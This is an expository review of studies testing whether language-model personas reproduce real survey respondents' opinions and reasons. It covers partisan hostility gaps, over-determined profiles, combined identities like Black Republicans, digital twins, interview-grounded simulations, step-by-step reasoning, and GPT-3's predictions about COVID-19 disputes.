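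The best evidence in the models' favour comes from a task in which they don't adopt a persona. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the guesses with the judgments of at least 50 members of each group. A single guess from a model was more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. Outsiders guessed less accurately than members, and women's guesses about men were especially poor. The model compared with both was more consistent across groups, so on this task the models didn't perform like outsiders.

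Amin and colleagues also found that one guess from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' own judgments. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an average of so few answers is imprecise. If 60 percent of a group finds a comment toxic, the average of four members' yes-or-no answers will typically be off by √(0.6 × 0.4 / 4) = 0.24, or 24 percentage points.

### Questions that members get wrong

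Members and outsiders are easier to tell apart on questions where their beliefs clearly differ. Political partisans' beliefs about each other are a good example, because survey researchers have measured them on both sides and found systematic mistakes. Kang, Moon and colleagues use these mistakes as a test in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025). They call a persona's binding deep if the persona answers as a member would, and shallow if it answers as an outsider believes a member would.

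One of their measures is the hostility gap. For Democrats, it is the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of Democrats on traits such as morality and intelligence. In a 2022 Pew survey, the gap was 1.63 scale points.

The researchers gave base models several kinds of persona. The simplest listed demographic facts, including party, as questions and answers. The most elaborate was a backstory in the form of a long interview with an invented person. The base model wrote the person's answers to up to ten questions from an oral history project, beginning with their life story, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. The researchers generated about 40,000 of these backstories and matched them to the real respondents by demographics. They also tested GPT-4o with a different procedure. Simulated experts, such as a psychologist, first analysed the backstory,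 and GPT-4o then reasoned about what the person would answer.

| Ratings of Democrats | Hostility gap | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real respondents | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| Mistral-Small, questions and answers | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Small, short backstory | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small, interview backstory | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o with simulated experts | 1.26 | 3.63 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

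The first simulation failed because, with question-and-answer personas, Mistral-Small's Republicans and Democrats rated Democrats almost identically. The model seems to have made hardly any use of the persona's party. Shallow binding would have produced a different failure. Partisans generally overestimate how hostile the other side is, so an outsider who relied on a stereotype to imitate a Republican should rate Democrats too harshly.

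Backstories helped a great deal, but for this model and this gap, nearly all the improvement came from the short ones, in which the persona had answered only "Tell me about yourself". The long interviews had clearer advantages elsewhere, raising the gap from 0.71 to 1.26 with Mixtral-8x22B and bringing the whole distribution of answers closer to the real one with Mistral-Small. Longer and more consistent interviews also worked better. Since the models wrote the backstories themselves, the interviews contained no new information from real partisans. As with the personas that improved when the prompt was rearranged, the models had learned more about the group than they showed when given only a label.

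GPT-4o's results show why comparing averages isn't enough. Kang and colleagues also measured how much more willing Democrats think Republicans are to subvert democracy than Republicans themselves think. The gap was similar for real respondents (0.445) and GPT-4o's simulated ones (0.460), but the effect sizes were 1.89 and 3.60. Dividing each gap by its effect size gives a standard deviation of about 0.24 for the real answers and 0.13 for the simulated ones, so GPT-4o's partisans disagreed with each other about half as much as real ones do.

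The third test measured what partisans believe about the other side's ratings. Real people think these ratings are more extreme than they are, which produces a positive gap of 1.18 for Republicans. With question-and-answer personas, Llama-3.1-70B produced a gap of −0.77, which is in the wrong direction. With interview backstories, the gap was 1.01. GPT-4o got the direction wrong for Democrats.

If a persona passed all three tests, that would be evidence against the explanation that it reproduces an outsider's stereotype, because a homeowner's picture of renters is unlikely to include the renters' own mistakes about landlords. But it wouldn't show that the model has the renters' reasons for their beliefs. A model might have learned only that the two parties think badly of each other, which would be enough to produce much of the pattern. The interviews also asked about the person's political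 views, so some backstories may have stated the hostility that the survey then measured.

The model could also have learned the answers from published research. The three human studies appeared between 2020 and 2023, before the developers released most of these models, and partisan misperception is a popular subject. A cleaner test would use a mistake that nobody has documented. Researchers could ask renters and landlords how much of the average rent is profit, keep the results unpublished, and see whether each persona makes the same error as the group it represents.

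However, a model's personas may not reproduce a finding even if it was in the model's training data. In 2019, a project called America in One Room brought 526 American voters together to deliberate. Its results, published in 2021, showed that participants were slightly less hostile to the opposing party afterward. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) gave personas of the same people the project's balanced policy briefing and compared their answers with those of personas without it. The table shows the change in hostility on a scale from 0 to 10.

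| | Change in hostility |
| --- | --- |
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models conform to their own stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing. GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile whichever party they belonged to, as they would if the model were applying a general belief that politics makes people angry. But the real participants had also talked with each other, while the personas had only read. The models' answers also changed in response to unrelated text. When the researchers replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the personas of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini became 0.75 points less hostile, more than three times the change that deliberation had produced in people.

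## Testing whether the persona is more than a few group labels

Two renters of the same age, income and city can still disagree about a rent cap. They also belong to other groups that affect what they think. One might be a Catholic and the other a Republican whose parents came from Korea. If a language model has a model of persons, its simulated renters should differ from each other even when they share a description, and those who belong to two groups should show the influence of both.

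Wang and colleagues found flattening in free-text answers, a sign that simulated people differ too little. But simulated answers can also vary about as much as real people's do, only in the wrong places. To detect this, researchers have to match each persona with a real person.

### How much a profile fixes the answer

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona consisted of 31 facts about one respondent: their country, nine circumstances (such as age, health and household income), and their ratings of 21 personal values (such as caring for nature). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two models from 2025, then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona.

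Suchecki and Florès predicted the answers from the 31 facts using a regression, which gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights that apply to a person. The predictions accounted for 19 percent of the variance (a measure of spread) in the real respondents' answers, compared with 70 and 73 percent for the two models.

Those percentages are hard to compare because the models' answers varied less in total. The table therefore gives every amount as a fraction of the variance in real people's answers.

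| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance the profile accounts for | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination: the persona's description determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the same facts determine a real person's answer. Gemini's answers varied almost as much overall as people's did, but most of that variation was between profiles, whereas most human variation is among people whose profiles lead to the same prediction. On the most extreme question, about whether children should learn obedience and respect for authority, the profile alone produced more variance in each model's answers (1.22) than real people's answers had in total.

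Noise may partly explain why people's answers are harder to predict than GPT-5-mini's. People misread questions and answer according to mood, and no profile can predict that. But Suchecki and Florès calculated that, to explain the whole gap, noise would have to make up more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers to a typical question. That is much more than survey researchers usually assume.

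The models' answers to different questions were also too closely related. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio,

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one of 15 uncorrelated patterns in the answers. If the 15 questions had nothing to do with each other, the ratio would be 15, and if a single scale determined every answer, it would be 1. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The models' opinions therefore had about five effective dimensions, where people's had nearly ten.

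One likely reason is that the models used the same few value ratings for many questions. Personal values carried about 70 percent of the profile's influence on GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 37 percent for people. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, GPT-5-mini relied mostly on the rating with the closest wording, for equal treatment and equal opportunities, which carried 67 percent of the influence. For people, that rating carried 14 percent, and country mattered most, with 36 percent. This makes sense, because someone can care deeply about equality and still think her own government already redistributes enough.

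The prompt may have exaggerated this effect. It always listed the values immediately before the question, and it described each persona as a "consumer", which is an odd way to introduce questions about religion and immigration.

### Asking again, and hiding the most influential facts

A single answer per persona could hide variety that the model can produce, so Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 personas. Two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5 percent of the time. The variance between repeated answers was 0.098, which is 12 percent of the human variance that the profile leaves unexplained (0.808). Asking one persona repeatedly therefore produces much less variety than exists among real people who fit its description. Each answer also came from a separate call, so nothing connected an unusual answer about trust with an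 unusual one about immigration, as a real person's character might.

In another experiment, they hid the three facts that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. In one version they deleted the three lines from the prompt, and in the other they kept the lines but replaced the values with "not recorded".

If a simulator draws plausible people, the answers of all 1,000 personas together should vary about as much after facts are hidden from the profile as before, because the population hasn't changed. The profile should account for less of that variance and individual differences for more.

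| | All 31 facts | Three deleted | Three "not recorded" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance the profile accounts for | 0.427 | 0.230 | 0.219 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.201 |
| Total | 0.613 | 0.428 | 0.420 |
| Answers on the most common option | 45.1% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

The profile accounted for less variance, but hardly any individual variation replaced it. Total variance fell by almost a third, and the answers became more alike. GPT-5-mini also relied more on the remaining 28 facts, which accounted for 0.184 of the variance when the model had all 31 facts and 0.230 when it had only those 28. In an earlier run, Suchecki and Florès hid only the most influential fact, and the next one on their list took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

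The results behind these averages varied widely between questions. For life satisfaction, hiding household income, health and main activity left only about a tenth of the profile's influence. On the two immigration questions and the one about interest in politics, the profile's influence grew.

Suchecki and Florès compare the model to a judge who estimates something unknown from a few cues and moves on to the next cue when the best one is missing. They say this comparison describes the model's answers, not its internal workings. The description is closer to someone estimating what a stranger thinks than to someone answering as that stranger.

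### Why groups can come out right and individuals wrong

Over-determination can explain why the same simulation looks good for groups and bad for individuals. The conditional mean is the average answer of real people who share a given profile. Any person's answer is then

answer = conditional mean + individual difference

Within each profile, the individual differences average zero, so they are uncorrelated with anything calculated from the profile alone. The conditional mean accounts for 0.192 of the variance in people's answers, and its correlation with those answers is the square root of that share:

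√0.192 ≈ 0.44

Suppose a simulated answer depends only on the profile, apart from random noise. It can then be related to the real person's answer only through the conditional mean, so the two correlations multiply. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the conditional mean, which gives

0.59 × 0.44 ≈ 0.26

Suchecki and Florès measured a correlation of 0.28 between Gemini's answers and those of the matched individuals. For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 0.55 × 0.44 ≈ 0.24, and they measured 0.26. The small excess may come from combinations of facts that this kind of regression misses. Otherwise, the match with individuals is almost exactly as weak as we should expect if the answers depend only on the profile.

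Individual differences largely cancel out in a group average. Suppose five renters with the same profile rate their support for a rent cap at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and five homeowners rate theirs at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. A simulation that answers 6 for every renter and 4 for every homeowner gets both averages and the gap between them exactly right. But it is right about only two of the ten people, and its correlation with their answers is 0.33. Someone who checked only the averages would miss how poorly it predicts individuals.

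The real models fall well short of this ideal simulation. A regression fitted to human answers, using the same 31 facts, reached a correlation of 0.44 with individuals. The gap between 0.44 and 1 reflects information missing from the profile rather than a fault in the language models. The gap between the models' 0.28 and the regression's 0.44 arises because the models misestimate how the facts relate to people's answers.

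The models also got the general level of opinion wrong, by about half a standard deviation on average. For example, GPT-5-mini made 89 percent of its personas "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33 percent of the real respondents. Before correction for such shifts, the models' answers were closer to the conditional mean than the matched person's answer in only 36 percent of cases. After correction, the figures were 57 percent for Gemini and 62 percent for GPT-5-mini. The models were fairly good at ranking profiles from those whose members tend to agree to those whose members tend to disagree.

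### Whether a persona can belong to two groups at once

A prompt that says "Black" and "Republican" may produce a persona that reflects both labels or only the second. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this with eight models and 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel. Each profile combined up to three labels drawn from age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education. The profiles covered every combination shared by at least 20 real respondents.

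Rennard and Xypolopoulos looked at the model's errors, because an answer alone doesn't show which labels the model used. A model tends to make characteristic mistakes about each group. If it uses two labels, its answers for people who fit both should contain both sets of mistakes. The table gives an invented example, in percentage points.

| Error in the simulated answers | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
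| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black respondents | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Republicans | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | +10 | −20 |
| Black Republicans | +1 | +9 | −10 |

The error for Black Republicans here resembles the error for Republicans much more than it resembles the sum. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measure the resemblance with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of errors have the same proportions. In this example it is 0.996 for the Republican error and 0.91 for the sum.

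With GPT-4o-mini, a single identity won 78.4 percent of the contests, and with the other seven models between 75 and 81 percent. These win rates are hard to interpret, because the single-identity side gets two attempts at each contest, one for each label, while the sum gets only one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore ran the same contest on artificial cases in which they had fixed the right answer, adding random variation of the size they had measured in repeated runs. When the errors really did add up, a single identity still won 40.3 percent of the time. When only one identity counted, it won 84.3 percent. GPT-4o-mini's place between the two is

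(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87

where 0 means that the model combines both identities and 1 means that it uses only one. When they calibrated each model on its own random variation, all eight scored between 0.83 and 0.95. This includes GPT-5.5 (0.90) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.83), which they tested on only two waves.

Any error the models make about Americans in general is part of their error for every group, so adding two groups' errors counts it twice and puts the sum at a disadvantage. Correcting for this made little difference, and the corrected scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

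Real people's identities very nearly combine by addition, so it is fair to test whether the models' do too. For each real subgroup defined by two identities, Rennard and Xypolopoulos calculated the weights on those identities that best reproduced how the subgroup's opinions differed from the public's. Full weight on both identities would total 2, and the median total was 1.83. For the models, the median was 0.98, about the full weight of one identity, and most of it was on one of the two labels.

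The two totals aren't strictly comparable, since the human figure comes from departures from public opinion and the models' figure comes from errors. A stricter comparison uses departures from public opinion for both. In that contest, the sum won in 44.4 percent of cases for real subgroups and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Even with perfect addition, noise would have limited those figures to 49.3 and 29.7 percent. Real subgroups therefore reached 90 percent of their limit, and the model reached 31 percent.

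A third identity label added almost nothing. The sum of all three identities was the best explanation in only 8 to 10 percent of cases, compared with the 67 percent expected from a model that added them perfectly.

The models kept the identity that mattered more to real people in 53 to 58 percent of cases, only slightly above the 50 to 52 percent expected by chance. Race and religion influenced real people's opinions most, but the models kept race 9.5 percentage points less often than the human data warranted, and religion 5 points less often. They kept gender 12.5 points too often. The identities they dropped too often were mainly those of minorities. GPT-4o-mini kept labels such as Black, Hispanic, Asian, atheist and Jewish about 20 points too rarely, and the label White 16 points too often.

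Post-training isn't the main cause of the neglect of race, at least in the two open model families that Rennard and Xypolopoulos could check. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B already neglected race by 10.8 points, and post-training barely changed that figure. Among the newest models, GPT-5.5 neglected race somewhat less than older models did, but Claude Sonnet 5 didn't improve on them.

Prompting the models to integrate both identities or to reason step by step didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini, a single identity won 79.4 percent of the contests under the ordinary prompt, 79.5 percent when the model was prompted to integrate both identities, and 79.0 percent when it reasoned step by step. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 79.7, 83.1 and 85.5 percent, so a single identity won more often with either change. If these models had a working model of each group's reasons, an instruction to consider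 both should have helped. But both are fairly small models, and a stronger one might respond differently.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos say that their benchmark neither captures nor contradicts intersectionality in its original sense, the idea that people with overlapping memberships, such as Black women, can face situations that neither membership explains alone. The benchmark covers only how a group's answers to multiple-choice questions are distributed. Black women's survey answers about discrimination could be additive, meaning equal to the sum of two tendencies, even if their experience of discrimination was not. So a model that passed the test could still miss what is distinctive about their position. The data are also limited to American surveys in English from 2017 to 2021.

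These results partly conflict with those of Suchecki and Florès, who found that a simple sum of weights predicted most of the models' answers and that the influence was spread over seven or eight facts, slightly more than for people. Perhaps models combine ratings of personal values more readily than social labels. The methods also differ a lot. A regression over thousands of personas can find that many facts matter on average, even if only one or two matter for any particular persona.

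### Whether detailed personal information helps

Group labels may give a model too little information to simulate a person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used much more detail, building digital twins of Americans from each person's answers to over 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. The main results are from GPT-4.1, released in 2025.

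| Information in the prompt | Correlation with the person | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None about the person | 0.080 | 0.734 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.197 | 0.748 |

An accuracy of 1 would mean that every twin gave exactly its person's answer, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers improved the correlation somewhat but barely changed accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen, using the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both and be one point off each time. With full information it might answer 3 and 5, which is still one point off each time but puts the two people in the right order.

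The twins' answers were on average 0.132 away from those of personas with only demographic facts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.252 away from those of the real people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of stereotyping, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best possible forecast of someone's answer from limited information varies less than the answers themselves. Two forecasts will therefore often be closer to each other than either is to the person's actual answer. In the example of the five renters, forecasts of 6 and 6.5 would be half a point apart, and each would miss the renters' real answers by more than two points on average.

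The 500 answers raised the correlation by only about 0.05. Peng and colleagues also tried several settings and other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their highest correlation was 0.232.

Interviews have given much better results. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest current models, to simulate each participant. The table shows how often the model chose the participant's exact answer to a survey question, alongside some comparisons.

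| Source of the predicted answer | Match with the participant |
| --- | --- |
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from both | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Given only demographics, Opus 5.5 did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding the interview and the other survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic simulation and people's own consistency. These richer personas agreed with the real person more often than with a prediction from demographics, by 3.6 percentage points, so they weren't merely group stereotypes. They also differed more from each other, with the typical spread of their answers rising from 70 to 87 percent of the spread among real people.

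Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, the simulation company that works with Gallup, and a fourth holds equity in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

The difference between the two studies seems to depend more on how closely the personal information bears on the questions than on how new the models are. The digital twins still performed poorly with Gemini 3 Pro. The interviews and the General Social Survey covered many of the same topics. Even after Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The twins, by contrast, had to predict reactions to unfamiliar tasks from personality scores and reasoning problems.

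Park and colleagues' economic games, in which participants decided how to share or invest real money with others, support this explanation. Simulations built from demographics missed participants' choices by an average of 27 percent of the scale, and those built from interviews and surveys missed by 29 percent. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 28 percent, so the two-hour interviews about participants' lives didn't help the model predict their choices.

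Even so, some of the inferences involve more than looking up an answer. One participant mentioned being enrolled in school, which doesn't directly show whether they have a supervisor at work. The model could infer that a full-time student probably has no job and so no supervisor. This is a small step, but it combines a fact about one person with general knowledge about school and work, and it doesn't require a group stereotype.

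The results of Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, fall between the two. They used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people year after year. They built personas from respondents' background and their answers before 2023, then had three models predict later answers. In the task covering the panel's regular topics, such as health, work and politics, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of individual answers when it had no information about the person. Background facts raised this to 50.7 percent, and a summary of past answers plus the most relevant ones raised it to 53.1 percent.

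The match with whole distributions improved much more, as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.53 to 0.31. Jia and colleagues also grouped the real respondents by similarity of answers, then did the same for the personas. In nearly every set-up, the two sets of clusters overlapped no more than expected by chance. The personas did best on questions where people's answers vary little and for respondents with common patterns of answers, and worst for unusual respondents. A simulation that mostly reproduces typical answers would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

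### Whether describing a group requires reproducing individuals

A defender of personas could reply that a good summary of a group's view isn't meant to reproduce individuals. A historian can explain what trade unionists wanted in the 1930s without knowing how any particular member voted. The calculation with the conditional mean supports this reply. Even the regression fitted to people's own answers reached a correlation of only 0.44 with individuals, so a low correlation is weak evidence that a model misunderstands the group. Suchecki and Florès think simulated respondents may be useful for exploring ideas, testing the wording of questions and comparing broad segments of a population, but they reject using personas to stand in for individuals or to study differences within a segment. Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples, so he had no obvious interest in restricting their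 use.

However, disagreement is part of a group's view. A historian who reported what the typical trade unionist wanted, but left out the quarrel between those who wanted a general strike and those who feared one, would give a poor account of the movement. An over-determined persona leaves out most such quarrels. The model may still have the information, since post-trained models can often describe a division of opinion that their personas don't express, but anyone who relies only on the personas' answers won't learn about the division.

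The reply doesn't work for combined identities such as Black Republicans, because they are a group too. If a persona expresses only the Republican part of their views, it misrepresents the group and not just its individual members.

For now, neglecting one of the labels reduces accuracy very little. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos added up GPT-4o-mini's separate predictions for two identities, the average error for the combined group was 0.247, slightly worse than the 0.238 of its ordinary answers. When they added up the two groups' real answers instead, the error fell to 0.062. So most of the error comes from mistakes about single groups, and combining the labels properly would help only after those were corrected. Pollsters who need estimates for small groups can do better with the standard method, multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates a small group's opinions using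 information from larger groups that overlap with it.

The neglected label still matters to whether the model understands these people. Black Republicans may have conflicting reasons for their views, and a model of those reasons would have to represent how they weigh them. Dropping one label avoids the conflict, which is easier to explain if the model retrieves a picture of one group at a time. However, this evidence comes from tests that used only demographic labels. Park and colleagues' interviews let people describe such conflicts in their own words, and a current model given these interviews was noticeably better at predicting their attitudes, though not what they did with money.

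## Testing the reasons and not only the answers

If a language model relied on a stereotype of renters, it would probably make every renter persona support a rent cap, even one who plans to move within a year and needs a flat to become vacant. Four tests could show whether the model represents her reasons instead. Researchers can compare a persona's reasons with those that real people give, check whether reasoning before answering improves the match, ask about issues that arose after the model's training data ended, and change one consideration to see whether the answer changes.

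| Test | Stereotype of renters | Model of her reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for her view of the cap and why she holds it | Supports it, because rents are too high | Opposes it, because nobody will give up a capped flat |
| Have her reason before answering | Mentions the move, then supports the cap anyway | Works out what the cap does to people looking for a flat, and opposes it |
| Raise a new proposal, to offer empty flats to the building's own tenants first | Supports it, as a benefit to tenants | Opposes it, because she would be an outsider |
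| Reserve a fifth of capped flats for newcomers | Supports the cap, as before | Objects less than before |

A model could pass the first test by repeating a familiar argument against rent caps. The tests in the later rows are harder to pass this way because the argument has to affect answers to questions it doesn't cover.

### Comparing the reasons people give

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022), an early study of personas' reasons, used Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people's moral judgements rest on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. According to the theory, American liberals rely mainly on the first two, while conservatives draw on all five more evenly. Simmons gave models of the GPT-3 generation 3,000 short scenarios. Each prompt included a liberal or conservative identity and a verdict on whether the act was moral, and the model explained the verdict.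 Simmons then used three dictionaries to count the words associated with each concern. With five concerns, four models and three dictionaries, there were 60 comparisons between liberal and conservative personas. Only 11 went against the theory, each by less than one percentage point.

This shows that the personas used the right vocabulary. But the prompt had already supplied the verdict, so the explanation can't have led to it. Simmons accordingly calls the texts rationalizations. A conservative persona that often mentioned disgust and disrespect would also score well even if its argument made no sense. The result may not be very stable either. In *Political Bias in LLMs* (2025), political personas answered a moral foundations questionnaire inconsistently when they took it repeatedly.

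A more direct test is to compare the personas' explanations with what people wrote about the same choice. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) makes this comparison using 29 studies in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs, mostly for websites and apps, and answered follow-up questions. GPT-4.1 picked the most popular design in 53 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65 percent. The models' reasons differed from people's whether or not the choices matched.

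The models sometimes gave reasons that couldn't have explained any choice, such as the visibility of buttons that were identical in every option. Unlike people, they never said they disliked all the designs or complained about unfamiliar wording. All three researchers work for the research arm of UXtweak, a platform for studies with real participants, so they have a stake in the result. Taste in web design also differs from values. Still, the study shows that a model making the same choice as a person is poor evidence that it shares the person's reasons.

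Two other comparisons suggest that models give different kinds of reasons than people do. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two models explained why they condemned someone in a scenario about women and doctors. "Sexist" was among the five words people used most often, but not among either model's top five, which included more neutral terms such as "gender" and "outdated". *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a question about how drone operators should handle personal data. The typical human answer had one theme and 12 words, while the typical model answer had four themes and 31 words. Requests for data to be deleted were nearly three times as common in the human answers.

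A persona that lists four considerations will often include the one that matters to a real renter, so a test that only checks for overlap between their reasons would reward the persona for listing many considerations. A model of a renter's reasons also has to represent which consideration matters most to her.

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this difficulty by asking about one consideration at a time. A chatbot interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning. Models then read part of an interview and predicted, for instance, whether that person thought more reliable technology would increase or reduce support for cameras. The models were right 70 to 78 percent of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66 percent, and when people answered again two weeks later, their answers matched 85 percent of the time. So the models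 learned something about individuals' reasons from the interviews, though perhaps only by finding a relevant remark and restating it.

### Letting the model reason before it answers

Writing out the reasoning first might help a model that has information about a person's reasons but doesn't use it when answering immediately. A model that has only a stereotype should instead produce a longer defence of the same answer. Two recent papers seem to disagree about which happens.

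Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, found no significant difference in accuracy whether models answered directly or reasoned step by step first. They gave three models demographic facts about each of 100 people from the World Values Survey, then compared the models' answers to 16 questions on gender, politics and religion with each person's own. With either method, GPT-4o-mini gave the person's exact answer to 40 percent of the gender questions and 41 percent of the politics questions. With reasoning, Llama 4 improved from 33 to 42 percent on gender but fell from 35 to 32 percent on politics.

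In one example, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. His persona strongly disagreed. The stated reason was that, as a man from the 1970s with a middle education, he valued education equally for both sexes despite past norms. The explanation mentions his age and education, but neither supports the conclusion.

Yu and colleagues also had the models generate several claims for each demographic fact before answering, to try to bring out conflicting considerations. This made the answers more varied but not reliably more accurate. On half of the questions, the claims all took the same side whatever the person's demographics. None of the three models was a specialised reasoning model, so a stronger reasoning model might do better.

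Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained the models instead of only prompting them. They trained a separate copy of each model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. Each copy's training data contained the person's or party's answers to dozens of policy questions, but no description of them beyond a country label.

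In training, the model first learned from written arguments paired with the real answers. For the Swiss and American data, another language model had written these arguments. The model then attempted each question several times, writing its own short rationale and answer. It received a higher reward when the answer was right, which made the more successful attempts more likely in future. The table gives the results on unseen questions for Magistral 24B, the largest model.

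| | Swiss candidates | German parties | American voters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Known answers in the prompt, no training | 66.2 | 26.2 | 19.2 |
| Training on written arguments | 67.6 | 51.9 | 39.2 |
| The same, then rewards for right answers | 70.7 | 53.2 | 45.4 |

The scores are macro-F1, which gives each answer option equal weight, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common option. The full procedure scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

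These figures don't fully support the title. The models in the last two rows both learned to write a rationale before answering, so the difference between them comes from the rewards. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to give the same rewards to a model that answered immediately.

The rewards also depended only on the answer, the format and the length of the rationale, not on whether the real person would have given that reason. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with the statement that unequal chances in life aren't a big problem, and its reason was that everyone deserves an equal shot. After training on a right-leaning American's answers, it agreed, and its reason was that some inequality is needed to reward hard work. Many conservatives would give that reason, but the training data doesn't show whether this person would.

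The two papers are probably compatible. Yu and colleagues' models had a few demographic facts to reason from, while Berdoz and colleagues' models had learned from dozens of the person's own answers. Reasoning can't supply information about a person that the model never received. It also didn't help the small models that had to combine identities such as Black and Republican.

Even when reasoning improves the match, the stated reason may not have produced the answer. The model might settle on "support" as soon as it reads "renter" and then write a paragraph that leads to that answer. Researchers could check by replacing "I would never find a flat" with "I would pay less rent" in the persona's reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the reason probably had no effect. If it changes, the model may only be continuing the text consistently, whether or not the new reason makes sense for the persona.

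### Asking about issues that arose after training

A model can't retrieve poll results that didn't exist when it was trained. The best early evidence against pure retrieval comes from *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024), which asked GPT-3 about COVID-19. The study used the original version of GPT-3, which had not been trained as an assistant and whose training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic.

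Each prompt began with a speaker who was either a strong conservative and Trump voter or a strong liberal and Clinton voter. Next came a statement that a pandemic had become a big political issue, followed by one of 49 controversies, such as whether masks should be mandatory. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "I believe this is a". The researchers generated 500 completions per speaker for each of 179 wordings, 179,000 in all. They scored each completion by whether its meaning was closer to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea".

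The simulated partisans differed in the same direction as real ones in 84 percent of cases. Liberal speakers were more willing to be vaccinated and more supportive of mask mandates and business closures. Conservatives were more likely to say public health authorities were exaggerating the danger.

Although the disputes were new, liberals had already favoured government protection and conservatives personal choice on guns, healthcare and motorcycle helmets. A model could apply this pattern to masks without representing anyone's reasons. Many of the 49 issues were also variations on a few themes, such as requiring masks, ending mask requirements and letting people choose, so they were far from independent.

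Kozlowski and colleagues reply that other precedents suggested the opposite. Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and conservatives had been more willing to give up liberties for safety during the War on Terror. Liberals had a history of distrusting vaccines as unnatural and profit-driven. Psychologists had also linked conservatism to fear of threat and contamination. GPT-3 therefore had to weight some precedents more than others, and on most questions it gave the most weight to the right ones.

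GPT-3's explanations support this to some extent. When Kozlowski and colleagues had it justify its answers, the most conservative reasons for refusing the vaccine involved distrust of government and drug companies. Worries about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness came slightly more often from liberal speakers, so GPT-3 wasn't simply giving conservatives every argument against vaccination. They caution that these justifications may not have caused the answers.

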